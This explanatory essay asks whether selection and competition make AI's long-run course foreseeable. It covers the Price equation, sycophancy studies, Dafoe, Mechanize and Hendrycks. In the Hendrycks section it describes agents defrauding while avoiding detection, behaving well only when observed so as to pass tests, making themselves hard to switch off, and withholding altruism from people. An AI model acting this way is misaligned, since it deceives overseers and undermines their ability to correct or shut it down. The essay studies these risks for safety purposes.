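# Can the long-run outcomes of advanced AI be foreseen under competition and selection?

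## Selection, competition and what can be forecast

The long-run effects of artificial intelligence depend partly on which AI systems spread. Suppose several firms sell advice through AI assistants, and each firm tries out a few assistants and adopts whichever sells best. If customers come back a little more often to an assistant that tells them they are right, each firm ends up with a flattering one, even though no firm wanted or chose a market full of them. This is an example of selection, which is change in a population that happens because some variants leave more copies or last longer than others, whether or not anyone intends it. The customers' taste for agreement is a selection pressure, a feature of the environment that makes some variants spread and others disappear. How much of this outcome could anyone have predicted?

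El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated a small version of such a market. They had a language model write two sales pitches for a real product, let twenty simulated customers choose between them, and trained the model only on the winner. In one version they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. A Llama model trained this way won about 56% of its contests against the untrained original, and human judges preferred its pitches at about the same rate. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%, while its social media posts contained less disinformation. Still, under each of two training methods, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, although the models had been instructed to stay truthful.

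### When selection occurs

The standard account of what selection requires comes from *The Units of Selection*, in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation), those with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness (heredity). Fitness here means only how much a variant gains in copies, use or resources compared with its rivals, so a fit variant isn't necessarily a good one. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, treats a later wording of the conditions as a conditional statement that if a trait meets all three, we should expect it to evolve.

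The conditions do not mention genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture, which is why other writers have applied the conditions far outside biology. AI models differ in their design and training. Developers give some models far more computing power and users than others, and a new model often takes over the weights, data or training recipe of an old one. A model and everything copied or designed from it form a lineage. Firms differ in their routines, some grow while others fail, and the routines outlast the people who devised them. Firms also copy their competitors, and *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, counts this as inheritance across lineages. Such copying means that descent does not form a simple branching tree. Legislatures write different laws for the same problem, repeal some, and borrow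 others from abroad, often with much of the wording. People differ in body, temperament and custom, have different numbers of children, and pass on genes and, less reliably, habits.

Heredity is the first condition to check in such cases. If a firm prospers because its founder was lucky, its imitators inherit nothing useful, and its success does not change the next generation of firms.

Lewontin's conditions for selection do not include competition in the ordinary sense. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. So a booming market with room for every AI company does not stop selection. Selection can also act at several levels at once, and in opposite directions. In a mould that Lewontin describes, a mutant particle multiplies faster than its normal counterpart inside the cell, but moulds that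 carry only the mutant die. A forecast based on the particles alone would be wrong about the mould. Selection would conflict across levels in the same way if a habit won employees promotions but ruined their firm.

Lewontin called his scheme of three conditions for natural selection "a powerful predictive system", but he also wrote that biologists had almost no direct evidence of selection on units other than individual organisms. A population that meets the conditions will change in some way, but they don't determine what will change or how fast. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued from them that AI systems will come to act selfishly. Boudry and Friederich reply that a population can meet all three and still be only slightly Darwinian.

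### The Price equation

In 1970 the American geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. Let z be the trait of each variant and w its fitness, and let Z and W be the averages of the two across the population. Let d be the difference between a variant and its copies in the trait. Then, with Cov for covariance and E for an average over the population:

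change in Z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

The first term, selection, is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to be fitter, negative when they tend to be less fit, and zero when all variants are alike. The second term, transmission, is the change between originals and their copies, weighted toward originals that leave more copies.

Suppose half of a population of assistants flatter and have fitness w = 1.1, while the other half are plain and have w = 1.0. Let z be 1 for a flatterer and 0 for a plain assistant, so that its average Z, the flattering share, is 0.5. Average fitness is 1.05. The covariance of w and z is the average of w × z (0.55) minus the product of their averages (0.525), which is 0.025. Dividing by average fitness gives about 0.024. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero, and the flattering share rises from 50% to about 52.4% in one round.

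Hardly anyone would notice, but each round multiplies the ratio of flatterers to plain assistants by 1.1. After 50 rounds the ratio is about 117 to 1, so about 99% of the assistants are flatterers. By then selection has almost stopped because little variation is left for it to act on. The fiftieth round adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the flatterers' share.

The result changes if developers retrain the assistants as they copy them, and 5% of the flatterers' copies come out plain. In the first round, selection still adds 2.4 points to the flattering share, but transmission removes 2.6, so the share falls to 49.8%. Over many rounds it settles at 45%, whereas with exact copying the flatterers take over almost completely.

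Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, can also spread when nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question included a user's suggestion, and the researchers varied how often these suggestions were right. With four options, following suggestions that were right half the time earned more reward than guessing at random. Models trained on suggestions at least that accurate also followed almost every wrong suggestion, while models trained on suggestions that were right 25% of the time or less did not. Deference had become a correlated trait, one that changes without direct reward because it is tied to another trait under selection.

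The population in this experiment is the set of answers the model might give, and training makes some more probable and others less. Soubki and colleagues estimated Price's selection term at each training step and added up the estimates. The total was within 0.033 of the change in deference they measured directly, on a scale from 0 (suggestions have no effect) to 1 (the model always follows them).

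The fit is close, but it was made after the fact. Soubki and colleagues stress that the equation accounts for change and does not forecast it. The equation is true of every population by arithmetic, and using it to predict next year requires already knowing next year's fitnesses. The figure of 99% after 50 rounds depends entirely on the assumption that flatterers keep exactly the same advantage throughout.

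### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A firm in the advice market wants assistants that give good advice. It cannot easily measure the quality of advice, so it counts how many customers return. The return rate is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what people want. When people select on a proxy, it can become a less reliable measure of what they want. This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

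The flattery example shows how this can happen to a sensible proxy. Suppose the market also has a third kind of assistant, useless ones with a fitness of 0.5 that customers soon abandon. The useless assistants give good advice 20% of the time, the plain ones 80% and the flatterers 60%, and the market starts with equal numbers of each. At first the proxy works. The useless assistants disappear, and the proportion of good advice across the market rises from 53% to 67% in five rounds. After that, return rates differ only between the plain assistants and the flatterers, and customers prefer the flatterers even though their advice is worse. By round 50 the proportion of good advice has fallen to 60%. The average return rate has risen in every round, so a manager who watched only that figure would have seen nothing wrong.

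In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on standard tests and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reaction. Within days it withdrew the model, which was validating people's doubts and fuelling their anger. The company believes that the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because the flattery was obvious once the model was in wide use, but a subtler trait might have lasted much longer.

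### Three kinds of forecast

Someone who asks whether the outcome of such a process is foreseeable may mean any of three kinds of forecast. An event forecast is a prediction that a particular thing will happen by a particular date, such as that flattering assistants will hold 99% of the market by round 50. A directional forecast is a prediction only of which way a trait or institution will tend to change, such as that the flattering share will rise. An end-state forecast is a prediction of the state the process will settle into, whatever path it takes, such as that nearly every assistant will flatter.

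With exact copying, predicting the direction and end state in the flattery example requires knowing only that flatterers have some lasting advantage. Predicting the date also requires knowing the size of that advantage. Flatterers pass 99% in round 26 with a fitness of 1.2, in round 49 with 1.1, and in round 462 with 1.01. If a round takes a year, mistaking a 1% advantage for a 10% one puts the forecast off by about four centuries.

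In other cases, the end state is easier to foresee than the direction of change. When developers correct 5% of the flatterers' copies, the flattering share moves towards 45% from any starting point above zero. A forecaster who does not know the present share can therefore predict the final one, but not whether the share will rise or fall. Sometimes only an event can be foreseen. A company that has announced a retirement date for a model will very probably keep to it, but nobody can work out from the announcement which traits the model's successors will have.

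*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines what can be guaranteed about long-run outcomes when each type's fitness stays fixed. If copying is exact, average fitness never falls, and the fittest type present at the start takes over. With a finite number of types and random copying errors, the population generally settles into a fixed mixture. But if AI systems design successors unlike themselves and never return to an earlier design, neither result is guaranteed without further assumptions.

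Some experimental evidence supports directional forecasts. In a second test, Soubki and colleagues selected fifteen internal features of a language model before training it. Features initially associated with correct answers generally grew stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally weakened, but the amount and path of change varied from feature to feature.

Forecasting the direction of change requires knowing which way selection pushes, and for flattery that is uncertain. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an assistant about a real quarrel of theirs. The assistant either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to the one that endorsed them, which is close to the example's 1.1, though a stated intention is weaker evidence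 than an actual return. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary assistant, which already flattered, with one told to flatter more. People found the second slightly less useful and were, if anything, less keen to use it again. Across the models on the market, flattery had shown no clear upward trend since 2024. The two results are consistent if people like some flattery but tire of a lot of it. In that case, selection would push both blunt and fawning assistants towards moderate flattery, and a forecast of ever more flattery would be wrong.

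Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers whether talking to the ordinary assistant would push people further towards what they were already inclined to do, and about 82% said it would. But in the experiment, with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, the conversations on average drew people's choices closer together. Although the assistant did flatter people, as expected, it also seems to have given them enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. A forecaster can therefore be right that a trait will spread but wrong about how it will affect people.

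### An old question

The English writer Samuel Butler seems to have been the first to raise this question, in his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. A newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it in June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler asked of mechanical progress: "In what direction is it tending? What will be its upshot?" He predicted that machines would become ever more able to regulate themselves, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He gave no date, calling the upshot "simply a question of time".

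Butler thought that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for animals. This is a breeder scenario, in which people decide which systems to copy and by what criteria. He thought machines might reproduce by themselves only in the remote future. That would bring an ecosystem scenario, in which systems spread or vanish depending on their own success in an open environment, and no one decides which to copy. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, which would have required every owner to agree, and he half conceded that it was already too late.

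The firms in the advice market could try a milder agreement. If they all corrected one in ten of the flatterers' copies instead of one in twenty, flattery would die out. But they would first have to know that flattery was the trait to correct, and what else would change along with it. This raises two questions about AI systems and the institutions and people around them. Does selection make the long-run outcome foreseeable, even though nobody intends it? Does cooperation make it any more foreseeable when those who cooperate understand little of what their choices will lead to?

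## The view that competition sets the long-run course

Several writers think selection makes the long run foreseeable, at least in outline, because states and firms compete. On this view, people can live as they like only until a rival who lives differently becomes strong or rich enough to displace them. So a forecaster who knows what wins wars and markets can predict roughly how history will go without knowing much about the people involved.

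### Dafoe's defence of determinism

The most careful version of this argument comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. When he published *On Technological Determinism* in 2015, scholars of technology mostly used the word "determinism" to dismiss one another's work. Dafoe used it for a family of claims that technology plays a large part in shaping society. He discussed these claims again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. By then he was a director at Google DeepMind, one of the companies racing to build advanced AI.

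The mildest claim is that people build their politics into things. Paris has long straight boulevards partly because they let cavalry reach a riot. A second is that large systems gain momentum. Once Americans had spread their cities out for the car, they couldn't easily go back to walking. The political theorist Langdon Winner described societies as adrift on a "sea of unintended consequences". Older writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul went furthest, describing technology almost as a force with its own direction. If cities have momentum, their next twenty years are fairly easy to foresee, but if societies are adrift, hardly anything is. Only Mumford and Ellul's claim implies a direction for the long run, and it needs an explanation of what keeps technology on course.

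Dafoe observes that whether scholars accept such a claim depends a good deal on how closely they look. Those who study the decisions of particular engineers see rival designs, dead ends and arguments, and conclude that the bicycle could have turned out differently. Others compare centuries, see that transport has become faster, buildings taller and the energy that societies command greater, and conclude that individual choices can't explain these trends. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right at their own scale. Someone who studies wind and thrown stones can explain the ripples on the sea and still miss that the Moon raises the tide. But anyone who attributes long-run trends to a large-scale cause needs to explain how that cause produces them.

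Dafoe's mechanism, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, is a form of selection among societies. Communities adopt tools and customs for many reasons, including taste, faith and local politics. But any way of life needs resources to last, and eventually one community adopts something that makes it richer or militarily stronger. Its neighbours must then copy it or lose territory, trade and people to it. Either way, the new practice spreads. After this has happened many times, the surviving communities resemble each other in whatever affects wealth and power, though they may still differ in everything else.

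Military competition can drive reform with little actual fighting. Aircraft designers use wind tunnels so they don't have to crash a plane to discover that a wing is bad, and rulers likewise imagine a defeat and reform before it happens. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. It helps explain why historians who study a single place and decade see so little military competition. Wars are rare on that scale, and the ministers who modernise an army may talk about national greatness and hardly mention survival.

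His best example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, by his account, the state gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and for some two centuries the country wanted little to do with the outside world. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government began copying Western industry. The case supports the mechanism, but it also shows how slowly it can work when a country is protected, as Japan was by the sea. A prediction in 1650 that foreign rivals would soon force Japan to rearm would have been wrong by about two centuries.

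A broader test is *Technological Change and the International System*, a statistical study of how fast countries adopted twenty key technologies over the past two centuries. Countries adopted them faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. We would expect this from Dafoe's mechanism, although the study covers how fast countries adopt technologies, not which technologies appear. Competition may shape institutions in a similar way. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over other ways of organising power, partly because their more orderly economies went with a greater capacity to wage war.

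### Mechanize's stronger claim

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They also think AI that fully replaces human labour is bound to come, because a machine that replaces a worker can multiply without limit, while a tool still needs a person to use it.

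People who hold this view cite simultaneous invention as their main evidence. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton considered such coincidences the normal pattern in science, and thought the discoveries that needed explaining were those made only once.

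Suppose that 20 teams work independently on a problem and each has a 5% chance of solving it in any given year. A single team would need 20 years on average, but with 20 teams the first success comes after about 1.6 years on average. If one team quits on principle, that success comes about 17 days later on average. So engineers who refuse to work on a technology delay it very little, as long as the other teams are independent. If all 20 rely on one funder or one published idea, a single decision can delay them all.

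Hall and Héroult weren't independent in that stronger sense, since both drew on the same chemistry and worked in the same industrial economy. Their coincidence suggests that this economy would have had cheap aluminium without either of them, but not that a different civilisation would have. For evidence from a separate civilisation, Barnett and colleagues turn to Mexico. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years, yet it too had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. The comparison is good, but it amounts to a sample of two, because the Spanish shared most of what they had with the rest of Eurasia.

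In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers with historical counterexamples. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI meant to serve individual people, so he has a commercial interest too.) The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas and built no carts. Greek craftsmen made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Drago also objects that no evidence could count against the stream argument, because its defenders can say that a technology people gave up wasn't decisive and that people who haven't adopted one yet are only late.

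He has a point, because Barnett and colleagues do set awkward cases aside. They discount America's retreat from nuclear power, since coal and gas could take its place, and the absence of human cloning, since its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear. They rest their case on technologies that governments failed to contain, such as nuclear weapons, the printing press and encryption. That leaves the narrower claim that people can't permanently forgo a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. This claim is easier to defend, and it can be tested if someone says beforehand which technologies qualify.

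Drago thinks AI that assists workers could become a good enough substitute for AI that replaces them if talented engineers and investors back it early. He compares it to solar power, which governments subsidised while it was uneconomic. Manufacturers learned to make it cheaply, and it now competes with fossil fuels. Competition still determined which energy source spread, but the subsidies had raised solar power's fitness. The analogy is limited because electricity from a solar panel is as useful as electricity from coal, whereas nobody knows whether people with AI assistants can keep up with AI that works alone. Dafoe takes this kind of steering seriously but doubts that it is often feasible. It requires finding two paths that are both open, which investors would pay a lot to know, and foreseeing where each one leads.

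Mechanize profits if engineers believe that automation is inevitable. According to its *How to fully automate software engineering*, the company's immediate goal is to end the shortage of realistic environments for training AI agents, and the essay on inevitability ends with a job advertisement. Drago remarks that people who believed their cause inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. That isn't quite fair, since the founders claim that someone will automate the economy in any case and say openly that they want it sooner. Their financial interest is still a good reason to check their examples.

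### Societies that took another path

Matthijs Maas, who writes on the history of technology and the future of AI, has collected cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged. In *No True Scotland* he argues that determinists can't dismiss such cases merely because they are premodern. Cahokia, on the Mississippi, was a large, hierarchical society that had no writing. Pacific islanders made navigational charts from sticks. The cities of the Indus valley had trade, a script and monuments, but seem to have been far more equal than other early states. Maas adds that the record is biased against such cases, since societies that built in wood left little for archaeologists to find.

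The obvious reply is that these societies could differ because they faced little pressure from rivals. Maas grants that competition can matter a great deal and leaves the subject for later, but some of the cases already bear on it. Cahokia had no neighbour of its own size. The Aztecs, who had no carts, fought rivals who had none either. Their empire fell within two years of the Spaniards' arrival, though smallpox and the Spaniards' local allies contributed heavily. Japan rearmed once steamships could reach it. In each case, either the difference lasted while the society was sheltered, or we cannot tell how the society would have fared against a strong rival.

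The Khitan are harder to explain away. They ruled the steppe and part of northern China as the Liao dynasty, with one administration for herders and another for farmers. This unusual arrangement lasted about two centuries beside Song China, a richer rival that paid them silver and silk every year to keep the peace. Competition eliminates arrangements that lose, but two very different ones can both survive if they do about equally well. The more advanced society also doesn't always win. Maas points to the Sea Peoples, who prevailed over Bronze Age states although they lacked those states' technologies. So strong competition weakens the divergent cases but doesn't remove them, and a forecaster still has to know which arrangements win.

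Other critics object that a few people can redirect history at critical moments. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles, judged it false, and did not report an attack. If he had followed protocol, a nuclear war might well have begun. A determinist can reply that the survivors would eventually have built the same machines, but nobody can check that, and it might have taken them centuries. Competition corrects mistakes over many rounds among many competitors, so it can't be relied on to correct a mistake that destroys most of them at once.

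### What competitors give up

Dafoe and Mechanize focus mainly on which technologies and societies spread. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander asked what people lose as this happens. He took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for the process by which competitors bring about something that none of them wants.

In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from any one farm costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that removes it costs $300 a month. If everyone runs a filter, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, they all earn nothing.

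Alexander concludes from such cases that whenever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, some will do it, and the others must follow or go under. Afterwards nobody is ahead, and the thing they valued is gone. If this continues for long enough, competitors lose everything they care about that doesn't help them compete. Alexander describes four things that have prevented this so far: resources are sometimes plentiful enough for people to be wasteful, bodies have physical limits, firms and governments succeed partly by giving people what they want, and people coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three but thinks it might strengthen coordination.

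The argument assumes that every value puts those who hold it at a competitive disadvantage, but some values help them compete. A seller may gain from one lie but lose from a reputation for lying. If customers tire of heavy flattery, as people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seemed to, then some candour is good for business. To forecast that competition will destroy a particular value, one has to show that the value is a disadvantage over the whole contest, and one can't show that from the fish-farm example, for honesty or any other value.

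### Colonists at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used selection to try to predict how people in the far future would behave. Nobody can know the tastes or technology of civilisations that settle other stars, but he argues that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine what the settlers at the frontier do. In his model, "seeds" travel to "oases" around stars and grow into colonies, which launch new seeds towards more distant oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before settling it. Colonies can differ in how long they wait before launching seeds, how many they send, and how fast and far the seeds fly.

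Suppose, for illustration, that oases are 10 light years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. Colonists who spend 80 years building up before they launch advance 10 light years per century, while those who launch after 30 years advance 20. After 10,000 years, the early launchers' lineage is 2,000 light years out, twice as far as the other, and everyone at the frontier descends from them. But a lineage that launches after only five years soon drops out if most of its feeble seeds die. Hanson finds that the frontier will eventually belong to the colonists with the highest average speed that a lineage can sustain, whatever their ancestors wanted.

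Hanson can predict a lot from few assumptions because his model has a single measure of fitness and a great many generations. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenges the assumption of many generations. It contrasts his short hops with settlement over very long distances, which takes few generations and so gives selection much less time to act. In 1998, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders of each settled region and leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but agreed that one would have to work out a model to see.

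The model also assumes that the colonists don't coordinate. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, because uncoordinated competition lets biologists predict behaviour from selection. Kulveit makes a similar objection to Mechanize in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, arguing that humanity coordinates badly now but that a civilisation able to act on purpose could choose its technologies. The extreme case of coordination is a singleton, a single power with no rival. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) expects rivalry between states to end in one.

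### Direction without dates

If Dafoe is right, societies with dangerous rivals will keep adopting whatever makes them richer or stronger. This is a reason to expect wide use of advanced AI in industry and armies, even under governments that would rather have waited. This forecast is directional and holds only while the rivalry lasts. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments.

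Dates are harder to foresee, but not always impossible. The basic ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful, and Dafoe argues that once computers were cheap, someone was likely to find the ideas soon. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago counters that AI arrived decades early because of particular choices, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models. Both views could be partly right, because the cost of computing sets the earliest date for an invention and the choices of a few companies help decide how soon after that it comes.

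A correct forecast of the end state can still leave out most of what people care about. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist who nevertheless rejects Mechanize's conclusions, gives the example of the British Empire, which was too costly to last, so its large colonies were always going to become independent. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully. Independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, so an Indian who knew in 1940 that British rule would end still knew very little about what was coming.

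Likewise, the spread of automation doesn't guarantee that people will benefit from it. Barnett and colleagues expect medical cures and great abundance. But Drago points out that earlier in 2025, Barnett had put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence within a century at about two in three. The founders reply that governments will redistribute the wealth, as they already do on a large scale. But they don't derive this from competition, and a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them. There is a precedent in farming, which spread even though, according to Dafoe, it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

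## The view that AI systems will evolve traits nobody chose

Dafoe and the founders of Mechanize expect rivalry to push people into adopting AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that the same rivalry will also shape the traits of the systems they adopt. He focuses mainly on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and predicts that the ones that spread most will tend to be selfish, even if many developers want the opposite.

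He uses "selfish" as biologists do, for behaviour that spreads an organism's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends it. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal swallows them both. Flukes that affected ants in this way left more descendants, without any fluke planning it.

### From selection to selfishness

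Hendrycks begins by arguing that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and few people would dispute this claim. He expects many different AI systems, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. He adds that selection on software could be very fast, because programmers or the AI systems themselves might revise an agent many times an hour, whereas a human generation takes decades.

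It is harder to show that selection will favour selfish agents. Hendrycks points out that a company can see what its AI achieves much more easily than how the AI achieves it. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also profit from breaking the law. If both earn $1,200 a year honestly and the second makes another $60 from an undetected fraud, it has a 5% advantage. Other firms may then copy it without knowing why it does so well.

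That advantage depends on how well the law works. If regulators catch one fraud in ten and fine the firm $600 each time, the average gain from fraud falls to zero, and with a larger fine selection favours the honest agent. Hendrycks's argument therefore requires either weak enforcement or agents that are good at concealment, and he expects concealment. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. The regulators used the test as a proxy for clean cars, but cars that were clean only during the test could pass it. An agent that behaved well only under observation would pass its tests in the same way.

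An agent can also last longer by being hard to remove. If two agents are equally useful, a company will more readily switch off the one that works alone than the one that runs its payroll, inventory and email together. The second agent can survive this way even if nobody wanted the company to depend on it.

### Why altruism may not extend to people

Natural selection has produced much generous behavior. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and worker ants spend their lives raising their queen's young. Hendrycks reviews the standard explanations for such behavior and argues that the mechanisms they describe would make AI systems kind to each other but not to humans.

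One explanation is kinship. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, a gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so giving up one offspring pays if it gains a sibling more than two. Between a person and an AI system r is practically zero, and no benefit to the person is large enough. Hendrycks remarks that we are far more closely related to cows. Two copies of the same model, on the other hand, are about as closely related as anything can be.

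Reciprocity works between strangers, but only if the return favour is valuable enough. In the simplest models, an agent gains by helping when the value of the return favour, multiplied by the chance of meeting again, exceeds what the agent gives up. Suppose an AI agent gives up 1 unit to help a person, the person's return favour is worth 5, and the chance of meeting again is 0.8. The expected return is 4, so the agent gains by helping. If the agent becomes so capable that a person's help is worth only 1, the expected return falls to 0.8 and the agent loses by helping. Competition between groups doesn't protect people either, because once people contribute nothing, a group that includes them loses to a group made up only of AIs.

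Hendrycks argues that very intelligent systems would discover that harming people is wrong, and refrain from it, only if three things are true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and a system that knows them will act on them. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, and thought them independent, would give all three together only a 34% chance.

These arguments treat an AI system as if it had to survive and reproduce by its own efforts, as an animal does. But as long as people decide which systems to copy, a system can spread because it helps them, even if it is not related to them and they return no favours. The failure of kinship and reciprocity to make AI systems altruistic therefore matters only if people lose control of copying, or if competition leaves them no real choice about what to copy.

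### Markets and armies

Hendrycks thinks competition will leave companies little choice about relying on AI. Evolutionary theory supplies his premises that variation, heredity and differing fitness lead to selection, that selfish variants often beat altruistic ones, and that kinship and reciprocity sustain altruism only within limits. His other premises concern firms and governments, on which biologists have no special authority. He predicts that companies will hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper than staff, that those keeping careful human checks will fall behind, and that states will not agree to slow down.

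He uses the history of AI as his example for markets. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and became much stronger and much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, because customers want a product that does what they ask.

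He imagines military commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but would certainly lose the war without them. They might well accept the risk. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how each side could knowingly choose something dangerous to both.

Hendrycks therefore sees little use in distinguishing natural selection from deliberate choice by people. He would say that the market is selecting when a manager must buy the most competitive agent or go bankrupt.

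Hendrycks proposes several countermeasures. Developers could train an AI to consult a simulated "moral parliament", whose delegates represent rival moral theories in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be right. They could also build in an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and develop tools for inspecting a system's internal workings. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation. A coalition of AIs might restrain any member that tried to dominate, though this would fail if one became stronger than the rest combined, and would be disastrous if the coalition turned on people. He would also withhold rights from AI systems for several decades, so that people stay free to decide which systems to keep.

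He expects selection to wear down many of these safeguards. For example, an agent built to report its plans honestly might come to believe that a dangerous plan was safe. He therefore also urges companies and states to cooperate on removing the competition itself.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry give a version of the argument that depends less on treating markets as nature. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve.

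The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people control copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Researchers already breed AI systems routinely. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples, including AutoML-Zero, which started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. The standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Its self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved that exploited other programs' copying code.

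Some current research is hard to assign to either scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, tests the new version, and uses successful versions as parents of further ones. Müller and colleagues think such work is moving towards an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still choose the tests. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds, because without them regulators can't tell when a system has crossed from one scenario to the other.

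Breeding AI systems may not stay safe. Farmers bred cattle for milk and crops for size, and neither trait makes the animal or plant harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and human control depends on people having more of it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders judge a complex system mainly by its behaviour. Breeders can therefore miss rare failures. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

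### Inheritance without waiting for mutations

AI systems can inherit traits that their predecessors acquired, as the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly thought animals could. A blacksmith's children, for example, don't inherit the muscles he built at the forge. Developers can write what one system has learned into the parameters of its successors. They can also store a new skill in an adapter, a small set of added parameters, or merge the parameters of two models into one.

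Useful parts can also move between unrelated lineages. Bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene that evolved in very different bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a parallel that Müller and colleagues draw, in which a language model could work out which ability it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides it.

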